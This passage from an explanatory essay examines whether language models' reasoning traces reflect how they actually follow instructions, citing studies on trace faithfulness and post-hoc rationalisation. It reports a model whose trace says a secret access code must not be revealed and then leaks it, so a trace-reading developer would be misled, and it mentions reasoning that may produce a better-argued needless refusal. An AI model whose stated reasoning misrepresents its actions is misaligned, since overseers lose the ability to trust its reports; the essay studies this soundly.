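One of Kwon and colleagues' examples is a prompt that limits reasoning to fewer than five words. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace opens with a sentence noting that the user wants reasoning in under five words, which already breaks the limit. A model can mention an instruction or its purpose without being guided by either.

Kariyappa and Suh found a more serious case. A system prompt contained a secret access code and an instruction never to include it in a response. A user then asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that the response must not contain the code, but then included the code in the response. A developer who read only the trace would have thought the model had handled the request correctly.

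Senthil Kumar scored how relevant each reasoning trace in IFEval was to the rule being tested, then correlated that score with whether the answer followed the rule. The correlation was about 0.02 for rules that involve counting and coordination, −0.05 for rules about exact form, and about 0.15 for the rest. The scoring model was built for web search, so it may miss a good discussion that uses words that differ from the rule's, but these figures give no reason to trust an answer because its trace discusses the rule.

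The trace may also not have produced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests this by removing steps from the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In one medical question, about a man with ringing in his ears after chemotherapy, Claude Opus wrote two steps and GPT-5.4 wrote five. No step was necessary in either case. The steps may still have helped when the models wrote them, because a model that knows the medicine can fill in a missing step. But the written argument can't be the only support for the answer.

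*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) gives a broader measurement of what it calls post-hoc rationalisation, which usually means justifying an answer already chosen. The rate was higher for thinking models than for ordinary instruction-tuned models on difficult exam questions (40.0% versus 23.2%) and mathematics problems (22.9% versus 14.2%), but about equal on a logic test (33.1% versus 34.8%). So a model that writes more reasoning doesn't necessarily give a more accurate account of how it reached its answer.

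Reading the traces can also lead us to miss a purpose that affects the answer. In the guide-dog experiments, a rule's purpose affected the answers even though the traces rarely mentioned it. Changing the purpose and checking whether the answer follows is more informative. For example, the shop owner could explain her ban by lost sales in one system prompt, and by her lawyer's worry about claims regarding other firms' goods in another. An assistant that uses the reason should help with the lid under the first prompt and be much more careful under the second, whatever its trace contains.

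### When deliberation changes the outcome

Reasoning before answering is most likely to help when an instruction poses a problem that a model can work through in writing and the prompt contains the information needed to solve it. Ranking conflicting rules is the clearest example. The shop's price-matching offer may be another, because the assistant has to combine it with the ban on competitors' products. Reasoning also seems to help with checking a draft against a list of requirements, if the model is strong enough.

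Reasoning before answering is most likely to hurt when the right answer is simpler than the question looks, or when success depends on exact form. If the assistant starts its reasoning by treating the lid question as a standard request about a competitor, more reasoning may only produce a better-argued refusal.

Reasoning before answering often makes little difference. Higher reasoning effort barely changed most models' judgements about rules and purposes, presumably because they could already make those judgements without it. General advice to think step by step also did little on CORE-100. A model that overlooks that the car has to be at the car wash won't necessarily notice this by writing more about the distance.

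The shop owner would benefit from running both customers' questions at each effort setting, with and without her reason in the system prompt. If extra effort helps only when the reason is there, the assistant can apply a purpose she gives it but doesn't infer one by thinking longer.
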